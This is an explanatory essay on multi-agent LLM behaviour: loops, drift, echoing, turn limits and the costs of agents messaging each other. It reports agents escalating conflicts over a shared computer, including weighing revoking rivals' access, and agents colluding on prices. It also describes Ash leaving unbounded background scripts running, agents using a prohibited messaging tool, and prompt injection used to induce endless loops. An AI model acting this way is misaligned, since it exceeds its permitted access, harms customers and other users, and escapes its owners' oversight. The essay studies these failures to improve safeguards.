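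People in the same position would probably vary more in their approach, with some asking once and waiting, and others complaining or giving up. Copies of a model vary less because an LLM agent's next action depends on its model, harness and input text. If these are all the same, the most likely action is also the same, and the copies differ only through random variation in the model's output. In one of Anthropic's tests, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. In another, the researchers asked a group of agents to make something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

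This similarity makes rare mistakes more dangerous for a group. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of making a certain bad choice. On average, one of them will make it, whether or not their choices are linked. If the choices are independent, the chance that all ten make it is one in ten billion. If the agents always choose alike, the chance is one in ten. A shared system can usually handle one agent that polls too often, but it may fail when every agent does.

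A feedback loop requires agents to react to one another, and they can make identical choices without doing so. Ten agents may each independently decide to poll 30 times a second, just as two Wikipedia bots can edit the same redirect because a person renamed an article. Anthropic doesn't report whether its agents sped up in response to their rivals' requests, so the job queue is better evidence of copies failing together than of escalation. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and often run on different models.

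### Fixed rules and agents that can infer orders

Bordeebook's pricing program calculated its price from profnath's price alone. It had no information about why that price had changed, and it would have treated the hundredth increase exactly like the first. The two sellers' price multipliers determined the outcome in advance. The outcome varied with Anthropic's agents, even though they began every run with the same orders. Copies of the same model could end one run with a lockout and another with an apology.

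How an agent responded depended largely on how it explained the interference. An agent that took the others for attackers had a reason to defend itself more strongly, while one that worked out that they were following different orders had a reason to stop, because force could not make the orders compatible. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a recurring failure to consider the other agents' goals.

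An agent can understand the loop and still choose force. In one run, a Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access. It recognised that this could harm real colleagues, but weighed that against "an infinite deploy war" that would make the live system unusable. Its description of the problem was accurate, and a quick victory would have solved it as surely as a truce. Always giving way isn't a good rule either, because it would end the conflict by giving control of the machine to whichever agent was least willing to stop.

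LLM agents can also escalate a conflict in ways that bots following fixed rules can't. FrescoBot and Mathbot could only edit pages, so their disagreement over links didn't escalate in two and a half years. Anthropic's agents had control of a whole computer and found new ways to use it against each other. Fixed rules can still be useful as safeguards, because they can work without any understanding of the conflict. The exchange's five-second pause worked without any information about who was selling or why. The agents' own judgement is a less dependable safeguard. Mythos 5 agents used it to settle nearly every conflict between them, but older models from the same company left dozens unsettled.

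Even when agents understand one another, the result may be bad for everyone else. Anthropic also ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost them all the same. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents could exchange private messages, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

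Anthropic counts both results as collusion. The first clearly was, but the second is harder to interpret, because copies of one model with the same costs might well choose the same price without colluding. Either way, customers lose the benefit of competition. Someone who wanted *The Making of a Fly* in April 2011 could ignore the two runaway prices and buy a used copy for $35.54, but a customer in Anthropic's game would have found the same price at every seller.

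## Why two language models keep talking

The agents that fought over Anthropic's backend had incompatible instructions, which gave each a reason to respond to the others. Two language models can also keep a conversation going when they agree on everything and have no work left to do. Each message may be harmless, but it costs money to produce, and later messages cost more because the model has to process a longer history.

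A conversation between two language models can go wrong by drifting from the task or roles they started with, or by failing to end. Either can happen without the other, so drift isn't necessarily evidence that the models can't stop.

### Why every message gets an answer

Developers first train a language model to predict how a text continues, which produces a base model. They then train it to hold conversations, partly by having people or other models rate its replies and making replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Raters usually compare one reply with another, not with silence, so the model learns much more about what to say than about when not to reply.

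The harness is also usually designed on the assumption that an agent will reply. When it passes each final answer on to another agent, an agent can't finish a task without sending a message. Even an agent with nothing to add has to send a message saying so.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, describes a user who repeatedly typed "hi" to an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model warned that it would stop responding, then replied "[No response]". A person can read that as silence, but another agent's harness would treat it as a new message and start another run.

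Each model's reply also depends on the conversation so far. When a person talks to a model, much of that text comes from someone with their own purpose, but when two models talk, nearly all of it is model output. Each model uses the other's messages as evidence of what kind of conversation this is, so after six pleasantries, the most likely next message is another pleasantry.

### A thank-you loop

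Suppose Ana and Ben are back at work, and each has an LLM agent that handles routine email. Ben's agent asks whether Ana's company has paid his invoice. Ana's agent looks it up, replies that the payment went out on Tuesday, and offers further help. These two messages complete the task.

In the third message, Ben's agent thanks Ana's. Ana's agent replies in the fourth that it was no trouble and wishes Ben a good week, and Ben's agent returns the wish in the fifth. By the time Ana's agent writes the sixth, the last three messages in its history contain only pleasantries, with no question or task, and it adds more. Each agent's runs end properly, but every run ends by sending a message, so the loop gain is one, as it was with the absence notices.

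Moore's rule against answering automatic replies would prevent this loop, but it would also prevent the useful part of the conversation. If Ben's agent had marked the question about the invoice as automatic, Ana's agent would not have answered it.

Developers often try to end such conversations by instructing an agent to write a stop word, such as TERMINATE, when the task is complete. The harness closes the conversation when it finds the word in a message. Suppose Ana's developer has done this and Ben's hasn't. Ana's agent answers the question in the second message but leaves out the stop word because it can't yet tell whether Ben needs anything else. The third message shows that he doesn't, but it comes from Ben's agent, which has no instruction to write TERMINATE. Ana's agent could write it in the fourth message, and often would. If it writes only a courteous reply, its history now contains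 a goodbye without the stop word, and its next message, the sixth, is likely to follow that pattern.

A simplified calculation shows how much the pattern matters. If Ana's agent had a constant 10% chance of writing the word in each reply, it would send ten replies per conversation on average, and only about one conversation in 200 would continue past 50 of its replies. If the chance instead halved after every reply without the word, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, about 81% of conversations would never end.

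Even when a stop word appears, it may not end the exchange. If Ana's harness delivers the message containing it before closing the conversation, Ben's agent may reply to ask what TERMINATE means. Ana's harness might then treat that reply as the start of a new conversation.

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview contains a real exchange much like this one. Two copies of the model wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised not to answer if another symbol arrived, and the other thanked it and agreed to stop there. The next message was a turtle emoji, and more goodbyes followed. The researchers had connected the models for 30 turns, so neither could stay silent as promised.

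### Earlier conversations between programs

Much simpler programs could also keep answering each other. *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (Cerf, 1973, RFC 439) reproduces a conversation from 18 September 1972 between PARRY, which imitated a patient with paranoia, and DOCTOR, which imitated a psychotherapist. DOCTOR could always reply because it could turn the last sentence into a question or use a stock phrase such as "Please go on."

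PARRY produced the line "I went to the races" six times, between objections that DOCTOR kept asking the same things. PARRY could also produce a line to close the conversation, and it eventually did, saying that it had had enough and goodbye. DOCTOR responded to the goodbye as it would to any other input, this time with a bill for $399.29, and the transcript ends there.

In 2011, researchers at Cornell University connected two copies of the chatbot Cleverbot, which drew its replies from earlier conversations with people. The copies soon contradicted each other, and one claimed to be a unicorn. Neither these programs nor PARRY and DOCTOR grew more grateful as they went on. The gratitude in recent conversations therefore probably comes from how developers train current models, rather than simply from two programs talking.

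### Claude talking to Claude

In an experiment described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, researchers connected two copies of the model and told them, in effect, to do as they liked. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and turned to spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages.

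Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

Later accounts sometimes overstate how often the models completed the full progression. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) states that more than 90% of the conversations did. The system card gives that figure for discussions of consciousness and reports only that "most" conversations reached the spiritual themes.

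When the researchers let the models end the conversation at any time, the models did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, but they usually stopped before the spiritual language, the emoji and the silences. So the strangest material appeared mainly when the software kept prompting the models after the conversation had reached a natural end.

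Claude Opus 4 sometimes entered the same state even in automated safety tests, where another program gave it specific tasks or roles. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In one, the model began by planning a criminal network on the dark web and ended by writing Buddhist-sounding verse.

For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic repeated the open-ended test with 200 conversations per model. The typical endings had changed:

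| Model | How many conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Ecstatic affirmations, infinity symbols and emoji | 32% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The spiritual ending disappeared in the 4.5 generation and later models. Average emoji use per conversation ranged from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5, with Mythos Preview at 37. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's.

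Mythos Preview drifted less than the older models, in that its messages still made sense at the end, but it was no better at ending the conversation. If anything, it described this problem more accurately. Anthropic noticed that models sometimes began by inventing a small task to work on together, but that this structure faded within a few turns.

It isn't clear whether the newest models behave the same way. The contents pages of Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) list no section on open-ended conversations between copies.

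### All night at the vending machine

The models in those tests had no job to do, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar conversation between two agents that did. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices. In the project's second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and received reports from Claudius through a dedicated Slack channel.

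Staff sometimes woke up to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night and had got on to "eternal transcendence". In the published excerpt, Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement". Claudius calls this the ultimate final recognition and replies with its own "ultimate final response and conclusion", which repeats Cash's phrases and adds a list of completed metrics. Both agents describe their messages as final, but each message gives the other agent something to celebrate.

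The excerpt mentions a period of 12 hours 47 minutes, but that figure comes from the agents, who also claimed an infinite sales pipeline. Anthropic doesn't report how many messages the agents exchanged or what the conversations cost.

Cash was supposed to impose discipline, but it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. It approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. A third agent, Clothius, which designed merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work between Clothius and Claudius.

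Anthropic says that more aggressive prompting eventually stopped the overnight talk. The shop also moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 during this phase, and in Anthropic's tests the spiritual ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation. The change of model may therefore have helped too.

### Agents that forget which side they are on

Agents can also stop playing their own role and start playing their partner's, even in conversations that end on time. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied this behavior in *Echoing*. In one example, an agent booking a hotel room for a customer began to write like the hotel's staff and proposed a package. The hotel's agent accepted the package without correcting the other agent.

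The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer agent with three versions of the seller, making 66 combinations. The agents negotiated over cars, hotel rooms and industrial supplies, and a fourth setting covered medical consultations. Each agent had its own instructions, private information and tools, including one that ended the conversation. A conversation stopped when the agents completed the task or had each taken 12 turns. There were more than 2,500 conversations in all.

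To measure echoing, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, read each complete conversation and label whether either agent had abandoned its role, which one had, and in which message this first happened. People who reviewed a sample of 150 conversations agreed with its labels 91.1% of the time. The researchers analysed only the 93% of conversations that ended in a completed transaction, so checking only whether a deal was completed would have missed every case they found.

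The rates in the three commercial settings varied widely:

| Customer agent's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the setting |

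Size doesn't explain these differences, since the small Llama models did better than several much larger ones. Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less, in 32.8% of conversations compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Medical consultations generally produced less echoing, perhaps because the roles of doctor and patient are harder to confuse. But the rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose to 30% in these consultations, so a model's rate in one setting doesn't reliably predict its rate in another.

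Telling an agent explicitly that it represented only the customer had mixed results, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in most conversations. Reminding agents of their roles every few turns made the conversations disorderly. Making each agent fill in two fields, one for its role and one for its message, worked best, and echoing fell to about 9%. That figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models couldn't combine the format with tools, so it should not be compared with an average that includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst performer.

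Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Conversations with echoing were slightly longer than those without, at 9.6 turns compared with 8.7. Confusion might delay a deal, or longer conversations might just have more chances to go wrong. The agents had a way to leave and nearly always finished their business, so their drift didn't stop the conversations from ending.

### Repetition without training to please

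*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, neither of which had any training in conversation. The researchers gave the models no instructions. They wrote a single sentence to a file, which one model read and continued with up to 50 tokens. The other model then read that output and continued it. Each round lasted 25 turns, with both models writing once per turn.

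Of 50 opening sentences, 35 led to a repetitive loop. One round started with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of places the writer liked to go, such as the local grocery store, the local pharmacy and the local post office. Once one model produced a phrase like that, the other tended to copy it. The remaining 15 rounds did not loop, though some changed subject abruptly or turned into computer code.

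Neither model was trained to be agreeable, so repetition doesn't depend on that kind of training. It doesn't depend on a long history either, since each model received only the other's latest output. However, the models are fairly small and old, and the researchers always paired them, so the results don't show whether two models are more prone to loops than one model that reads its own output. Ko and Geiping cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which a single model, repeatedly paraphrasing a text, ended up alternating between two versions. Maiti and colleagues also ran every round for a fixed 25 turns, so they could not test whether the models would have stopped.

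### The same model with a different partner

Ko and Geiping asked whether a conversation's direction depends on the models in it. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, and others were different models. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and used these lists to compare where the debates finished.

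Conversations between copies of the same model ended in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic and whether or not the researchers assigned sides. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself, but pairs ranged from 68% closer to slightly further apart.

To measure who influenced whom, the researchers used the points where each model finished when it debated itself, *s*_A and *s*_B. If model A finishes at *m* when it debates B, the pull on A is

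α = (*m* − *s*_A) · (*s*_B − *s*_A) / |*s*_B − *s*_A|²

A value of 0 means A moved no closer to B's usual finishing point, and 1 means it moved the whole way. The average ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. All the models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner's usual finishing point, so a conversation between two models is not simply an average of their habits.

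Particular habits did spread between models. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models, and its partners began to do the same. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, the conversation itself was the main topic half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 were the most likely to make their partners more flattering.

### Comparing the explanations

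Anthropic suspects that training the shop agents to be helpful caused many of their problems. Ko and Geiping report the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion that the spiritual conversations arise because each model responds with a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. If every message were 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first.

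Training may also help explain echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents playing customers lost their role more often than agents playing sellers, and suggested that training data may favour the business's side of a conversation. An agent that has mostly learned to serve customers may slip back into doing so when it is supposed to play a customer.

But training to please can't be the whole explanation, because the base models fell into loops without it. Models also don't amplify everything they start with. In Ko and Geiping's debates without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support for a position rather than becoming steadily more extreme. Grok 4.1 also remained argumentative, with the lowest agreement score of the models tested. So repetition can explain why a conversation gets stuck, but the subject or behavior it gets stuck on probably depends more on the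 model's training.

Shekkizhar and colleagues emphasise the absence of a person, who would normally notice a mistake and steer the conversation back. This is plausible and fits the fact that Cash and Claudius went astray at night. However, none of these experiments compared the same agents with and without a person. Anthropic's tests with repeated "hi" messages suggest that a person's presence isn't enough. Mythos Preview responded with increasingly elaborate stories over 50 to 100 turns, then its replies shrank to single emoji or "hi". The user in those conversations added nothing new. If new information keeps a conversation on course, a tool result or a new customer order might work as well as a person.

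The Claude Opus 4 test with an exit best distinguishes between the explanations. Both versions used the same model, with the same training and the same partner, and neither involved a person. The only difference was that in one version the models could leave, and they usually did so before the spiritual stage. Their training and the lack of a person were therefore not enough to produce that stage within the time they chose to talk.

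Setting the experiments side by side shows how differently drift and failure to end can vary:

| Conversation | Could the models end it? | Drift in content | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, open-ended | No exit offered | Strong | Continued into spiritual language and near-silence |
| Claude Opus 4 with an exit | Yes | Mild | Ended after about seven turns |
| Mythos Preview, open-ended | No exit reported | Less, and still coherent | Often circled around its inability to finish |
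| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Yes | Loss of role, at rates that varied by model | 93% completed the transaction |
| Maiti and colleagues | No, fixed at 25 turns | Repetition in 35 of 50 rounds | Not tested |
| Ko and Geiping | No, fixed at 20 turns | Towards each model's own style | Not tested |
| Project Vend | Not reported | Strong | Sometimes continued all night |

Giving agents a way to end the conversation doesn't prevent drift, since the agents that echoed had one too. Stating a role in every message reduces drift, but two agents could still thank each other while staying in their roles. When the agents belong to different people, one agent's decision to leave isn't enough. If Ana's agent ends the conversation and Ben's agent sends a last goodbye, Ana's harness must also receive that message without starting another run.

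## What wakes an LLM agent and what should stop it

After Ana's agent says goodbye, its harness settings determine which events start another run and whether any limit applies. Developers choose these settings, often with only one agent in mind.

### What starts a run

Five kinds of trigger account for most runs, and another agent can set off any of them:

| Trigger | What happens | How another agent can cause it |
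|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | The harness adds the message to the model's input and starts a run | By sending a message or posting in a shared channel |
| Heartbeat | A timer starts a run at regular intervals so the agent can look for work | By leaving something for the agent to find, such as a changed file |
| Scheduled job | A task starts at a set time | By asking the agent to create one |
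| Hand-off | One agent passes its task to another | By handing the task over, or handing it back |
| Retry | A program calls the model again after a failure | By rejecting the work or returning an error |

*Agents of Chaos* describes the two timers in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent. OpenClaw starts a heartbeat run every 30 minutes by default and prompts the model to follow a checklist in the file HEARTBEAT.md. Scheduled jobs (cron jobs) run at set times, for example to send a briefing at 7 a.m. They can post their results in a chosen channel, where other agents may read them.

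If a heartbeat turns up nothing that needs attention, the model writes HEARTBEAT_OK and the software discards the reply. Ana's and Ben's email agents had no such way to stay silent.

OpenClaw's agents can also edit their own checklists. An agent that adds "see whether Ben has replied" will get that instruction every half hour until somebody removes the line. But the agents in the study rarely set up recurring work unless a person told them to, and usually asked for instructions instead.

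### How two triggers close a circle

Mumega's *What 1.191B Tokens Taught Us About Agent Supervision* describes first-hand a loop between a supervisor and its worker agents. Mumega's rule was for the supervisor to acknowledge each progress report and immediately assign the next small step. The workers reported after each step, so every report led to a new step and then another report. The supervisor's rule is sensible as long as the work eventually runs out. Reporting after each step is also harmless on its own, because the worker stops when it has no steps left.

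On 9 May 2026, this went on for about six hours and 88 numbered steps, and used roughly 1.19 billion tokens, an average of 13.5 million per step. There was no limit on the number of steps, only on each individual step. The account is self-published, and its token figures are approximate readings from the tools' own counters.

A timer can cause trouble even with a single agent. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that was told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept replying to emails it had already answered, because the instruction didn't define when it was finished with an email. The researchers took several days to get the instruction right. They first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail.

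An answered email stayed in the inbox, so it looked like unfinished work at the next check. Restricting the check to unread mail fixed this because reading an email marks it as read. In general, an action that leaves its own trigger in place will happen again.

This fault would be much worse with a similar agent at the other end. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents both answer everything in their inboxes every half hour, and Ben's agent has sent one question. After the first check, each inbox contains one email. That number then doubles with every check, reaching 1,024 after 11 checks and more than a million after 21, ten and a half hours in. Real agents would run into some other limit first. Restricting both to unread mail would reduce the loop gain from two to one, which stops the growth but leaves an ordinary reply loop.

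### A false alarm

For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a small group of LLM agents misbehave. Their test of looping began when Flux and another agent seemed to be answering each other endlessly on Discord. Flux's owner panicked and shut it down. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to get the agents to write more.

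The agents were talking to each other, but their conversation kept dying out until the person restarted it. If each message from the person led to four agent messages on average, the average chain had five messages, including the person's, and the loop gain was 0.8. A series of short chains like this looks much like one endless chain to someone watching the channel. The Wikipedia redirects posed the same problem because the list of edits didn't show what had triggered each one.

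### Four attempts to make agents loop

The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. Flux and another agent, Ash, received the instructions from a person who owned neither of them. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights.

In the first attempt, the person asked Ash to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, HEARTBEAT.md, which a scheduled job had updated. It checked again at increasingly long intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped. If Ash had followed the instruction literally, it could have kept checking for as long as the scheduled job kept updating the file.

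The second attempt made the agent's own checks the trigger. Ash was to write the time of its latest check into HEARTBEAT.md and watch that file for changes. Instead of looping itself, Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced that the setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. When the person asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

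For the third attempt, the person asked Ash to compare notes with Flux about their recent projects. Flux received its own Discord messages back, labelled with its user ID, and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in the channel to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash described the confusion accurately but didn't step in. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what was happening and ended the conversation. Mailing-list software guards against a similar problem by discarding messages that already carry the list's own mark, and a harness could also ignore an agent's own posts.

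In the fourth attempt, the agents were told directly to loop. Whenever one posted a message, the other was to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They started by discussing how agents should coordinate, and went on to design a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

Versions of *Agents of Chaos* differ on how long the relay lasted. The version the researchers posted in February 2026 gives at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens. It describes the exchange as still going in one place and as stopped by the owner in another. The version on the project's website reports that the relay lasted about an hour on 8 February, until the agents themselves stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it running. It gives no token total.

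The revised case study doesn't explain the change, but the shorter figure looks more reliable because the website links to logs from that day. Bau Lab, the research group behind the study, also invites corrections based on checking the paper against the agents' logs on its page *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions*. If the relay did last an hour, the result is nearly the reverse of the original one, because the agents stopped even though they had an instruction that gave them a reason to reply forever.

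That is still only one trial, and the timers may have affected it. Scheduled jobs in OpenClaw often failed until the researchers upgraded the software on 10 February, two days after the relay. With reliable timers, the agents might have continued longer. The researchers were looking for examples of failure, so the study can't show how often agents get into loops.

The background processes are stronger evidence of a problem. Ash and Flux ended their conversations, but Ash's two scripts and Flux's scheduled job had no set end. Each came from an ordinary-sounding request. Such a script can keep running after its agent has finished and its owner has forgotten the conversation.

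### How small 60,000 tokens is

Even if the original figures were right, the relay was cheap. Spread over nine days, 60,000 tokens is fewer than 300 an hour. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the exchange would have cost 60 cents. For comparison, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* says its coding agent costs large companies an average of about $13 per developer per working day.

The total also implies few messages. If it counts only newly written text and each message had 300 tokens, the agents exchanged about 200 messages, or 22 a day. If it includes the history that the model reread before each reply, they exchanged about 20, or roughly two a day. Ana's and Ben's absence notices would reach 200 messages in under two hours.

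An idle agent could easily use more tokens than the relay. A heartbeat every half hour starts 432 runs in nine days. If each run reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and finds nothing to do, the total is 2.16 million tokens, 36 times the relay's total. Nobody would call that a runaway, because the software normally works this way.

### Searching code for loops with no limit

Hou and colleagues searched published code instead of testing running agents. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering actions that are costly or add to stored data, without an effective stopping bound. A stopping bound is a limit on turns, time, messages or money that ends a run whatever the agent decides. The loop is called infinite because nothing guarantees that it will end, even if it usually stops after two or three rounds.

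Their tool, IAL-Scan, can't just look for the programming commands that repeat a block of code. In many agent frameworks (ready-made toolkits for building agents), a developer lists the steps and the routes between them, and the framework does the repeating. IAL-Scan therefore works in stages:

1. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, stored messages and limits.
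2. It draws these as a graph and finds the cycles, which are sets of steps that can lead back to themselves.
3. It keeps the cycles that include something costly, such as a model call, or something that grows, such as the message history.
4. It discards any cycle that an effective limit covers.

The fourth stage is the hardest, because a loop can have an exit that the program may never reach. For example, a loop that runs until the model stops requesting tools depends on the model to end it, so IAL-Scan doesn't count that exit as a bound. It also checks that a limit applies to the whole cycle and not just to part of it.

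One of the confirmed faults was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA had published as an example for other developers. The assistant calls a language model and checks whether the answer contains text or a tool request. If it contains neither, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and tries again, with no limit on attempts. If the model kept returning empty answers, the program would keep adding the same message, and each call would cost slightly more because the history was longer.

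IAL-Scan found 340 possible faults in 264 of the 6,549 projects. A language model filtered these down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, a precision of 91.9%. In each of the six false alarms, the loop had a limit that was hard to find in the code. One project relied on a framework's default of three iterations.

Precision measures only how many of the reported faults were real. To find faults the tool had missed, the researchers ran two other LLM-based methods on the same 264 projects and reviewed their reports. They found seven more, so IAL-Scan had found 68 of at least 75. The filtering step also made its results vary a little between runs. Two repeat runs found 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed faults.

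The 47 affected projects are about 0.7% of those scanned. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't measure how many agent systems can run away. The researchers excluded loops in which the agents do nothing useful but the code looks normal, which would include two email agents endlessly exchanging pleasantries. They also scanned only Python programs built with one of eight frameworks.

There is less evidence about how often running systems fail to stop. *Agents of Chaos* cites a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues that found circular exchanges and token-consuming spirals across seven multi-agent frameworks. It also cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who used prompt injection (planting instructions in text that an agent will read) to cause endless loops of actions, with a success rate above 80%. That rate doesn't show how often such loops start by accident.

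### Limits in current frameworks

An agent can't always stop itself, even when its model correctly decides to stop. In another of the *Agents of Chaos* case studies, a researcher pressed Ash until it announced that it was done responding. It announced this more than a dozen times, but each time it answered the next person who addressed it. Ash had no way to mute a channel or block incoming messages, so the harness kept starting new runs. The paper concludes that even an agent with perfect judgement would have failed without a mute function.

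Frameworks therefore provide limits that don't depend on the model. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers set a maximum number of turns for each run. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that exceeding the maximum raises an error unless the developer supplies a fallback answer, such as a message that the agent couldn't finish and needs a narrower request. The default in version 0.6.0 is 10 turns, according to a copy of the documentation hosted by Tessl.

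LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, counts steps through a graph of tasks. Several tasks can run at the same time in one step, so a step may involve more than one model call. LangChain gives the default limit as 25 steps per execution, after which the program raises an error. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a program can track its remaining steps and return what it has before reaching the limit.

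Microsoft's AutoGen lets developers cap the number of turns in a conversation or end it when a message meets some test, such as containing a stop word. An effective limit is evidently easy to leave out, since AutoGen projects accounted for 22 of the 68 faults that Hou and colleagues confirmed. Their study didn't examine whether developers make the same omission in AutoGen's successor, Microsoft's Agent Framework.

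A low limit can interrupt useful work. An agent that fixes failing software tests in four turns fits within a limit of 10, but a large programming task may need hundreds of model calls. When a run reaches LangGraph's limit, LangChain advises developers to look for an unintended cycle, or to raise the limit if the graph is complex. The example in its documentation raises the limit to 1,000. That is reasonable for a long task, but it lets a runaway agent take 40 times as many steps as the default does.

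Stopping with an error can also waste the work already done. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes hitting the turn limit and being unable to retrieve a final answer or the last tool result. The developer tried catching the error and running one more round, but got the same error.

One extra attempt is harmless, but if a program automatically starts a new run after every such error, each run stops at the 10-turn limit and the resulting error starts the next one. The fallback answer in OpenAI's toolkit can cause the same problem if it goes to another agent, which may respond to "please narrow the request" with a narrower request.

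### Why a limit on each agent can miss the loop

Suppose Ana's and Ben's email agents each have a limit of 10 turns per run. Answering an email takes two turns, one to look something up and one to write the reply. Each reply starts a new run for the other agent, with the count at zero. After 1,000 emails, the agents have used 2,000 turns between them, but no run has used more than two.

If one program instead ran both agents using OpenAI's toolkit and they handed the task to each other, the pair would stop after 10 turns in total. A hand-off in that toolkit changes which agent is active but doesn't start a new run, so both agents' turns count towards the same maximum. The two cases could use identical models and instructions and differ only in how the developer connected the agents.

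A limit can also cover the wrong part of a single program. Hou and colleagues describe an agent with a turn limit inside a larger cycle, where an evaluator keeps sending the work back. If the agent may take 10 turns per attempt and the evaluator never approves the result, nothing limits the number of attempts. Mumega's loop had the same structure, with no limit on the number of small steps.

When one agent can call another as a tool, their turn limits multiply. Suppose three agents each have a limit of 10 turns and use all of them, with the first calling the second on every turn and the second calling the third on every turn. The first agent makes 10 model calls, the second 100 and the third 1,000. The process is certain to end, but only after 1,110 calls, which its owner may not expect from a limit of 10.

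A turn limit on each run doesn't cap an agent's total turns if a timer wakes it, because every heartbeat starts a new run. An agent that uses all 10 turns at each half-hourly check can take 480 turns a day without exceeding the limit. The limit doesn't apply to background scripts, which run without calling the model, so a turn limit on Ash would have had no effect on its two scripts.

These limits all work as designed and are worth having, because each stops an agent that is repeating itself within a run. Stopping a loop between agents requires a limit that counts the whole exchange, which is harder to set up when the agents run in separate programs.

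### What agents spend on each other

*Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) gives the clearest figures for ordinary traffic between agents. They cover one small company's use of Anthropic's models from 1 to 8 November 2026. Turns started by a message from another agent accounted for 57% of the spending, measured in weighted tokens rather than dollars, and turns started by a person accounted for about 20%.

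Over eight days, the agents sent each other about 7,800 messages, or one every minute and a half. They sent another 1,457 through a tool that the company's rules prohibited using for messages. The company had given the agents few instructions about when to contact each other, and some agents simply repeated things.

The length of the agents' histories probably affects the cost more than the number of messages does. The model had to process about 500,000 tokens of context in the median turn that another agent started. A message as short as "go ahead" can therefore make the model process more than eight times the total tokens reported for Ash and Flux's entire relay.

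The traffic also seems to have slowed the work down. Around the same time, the company went from merging 33 code changes a day into its products to merging about 12. The median time from first draft to merging rose from 1.1 hours to 13.6, although the automatic checks still took 11 minutes. An internal review attributed the slowdown to agents waiting for permission from other agents and to long freezes on the main version of the code. A disk failure and a day of filming in the same week make the comparison less certain.

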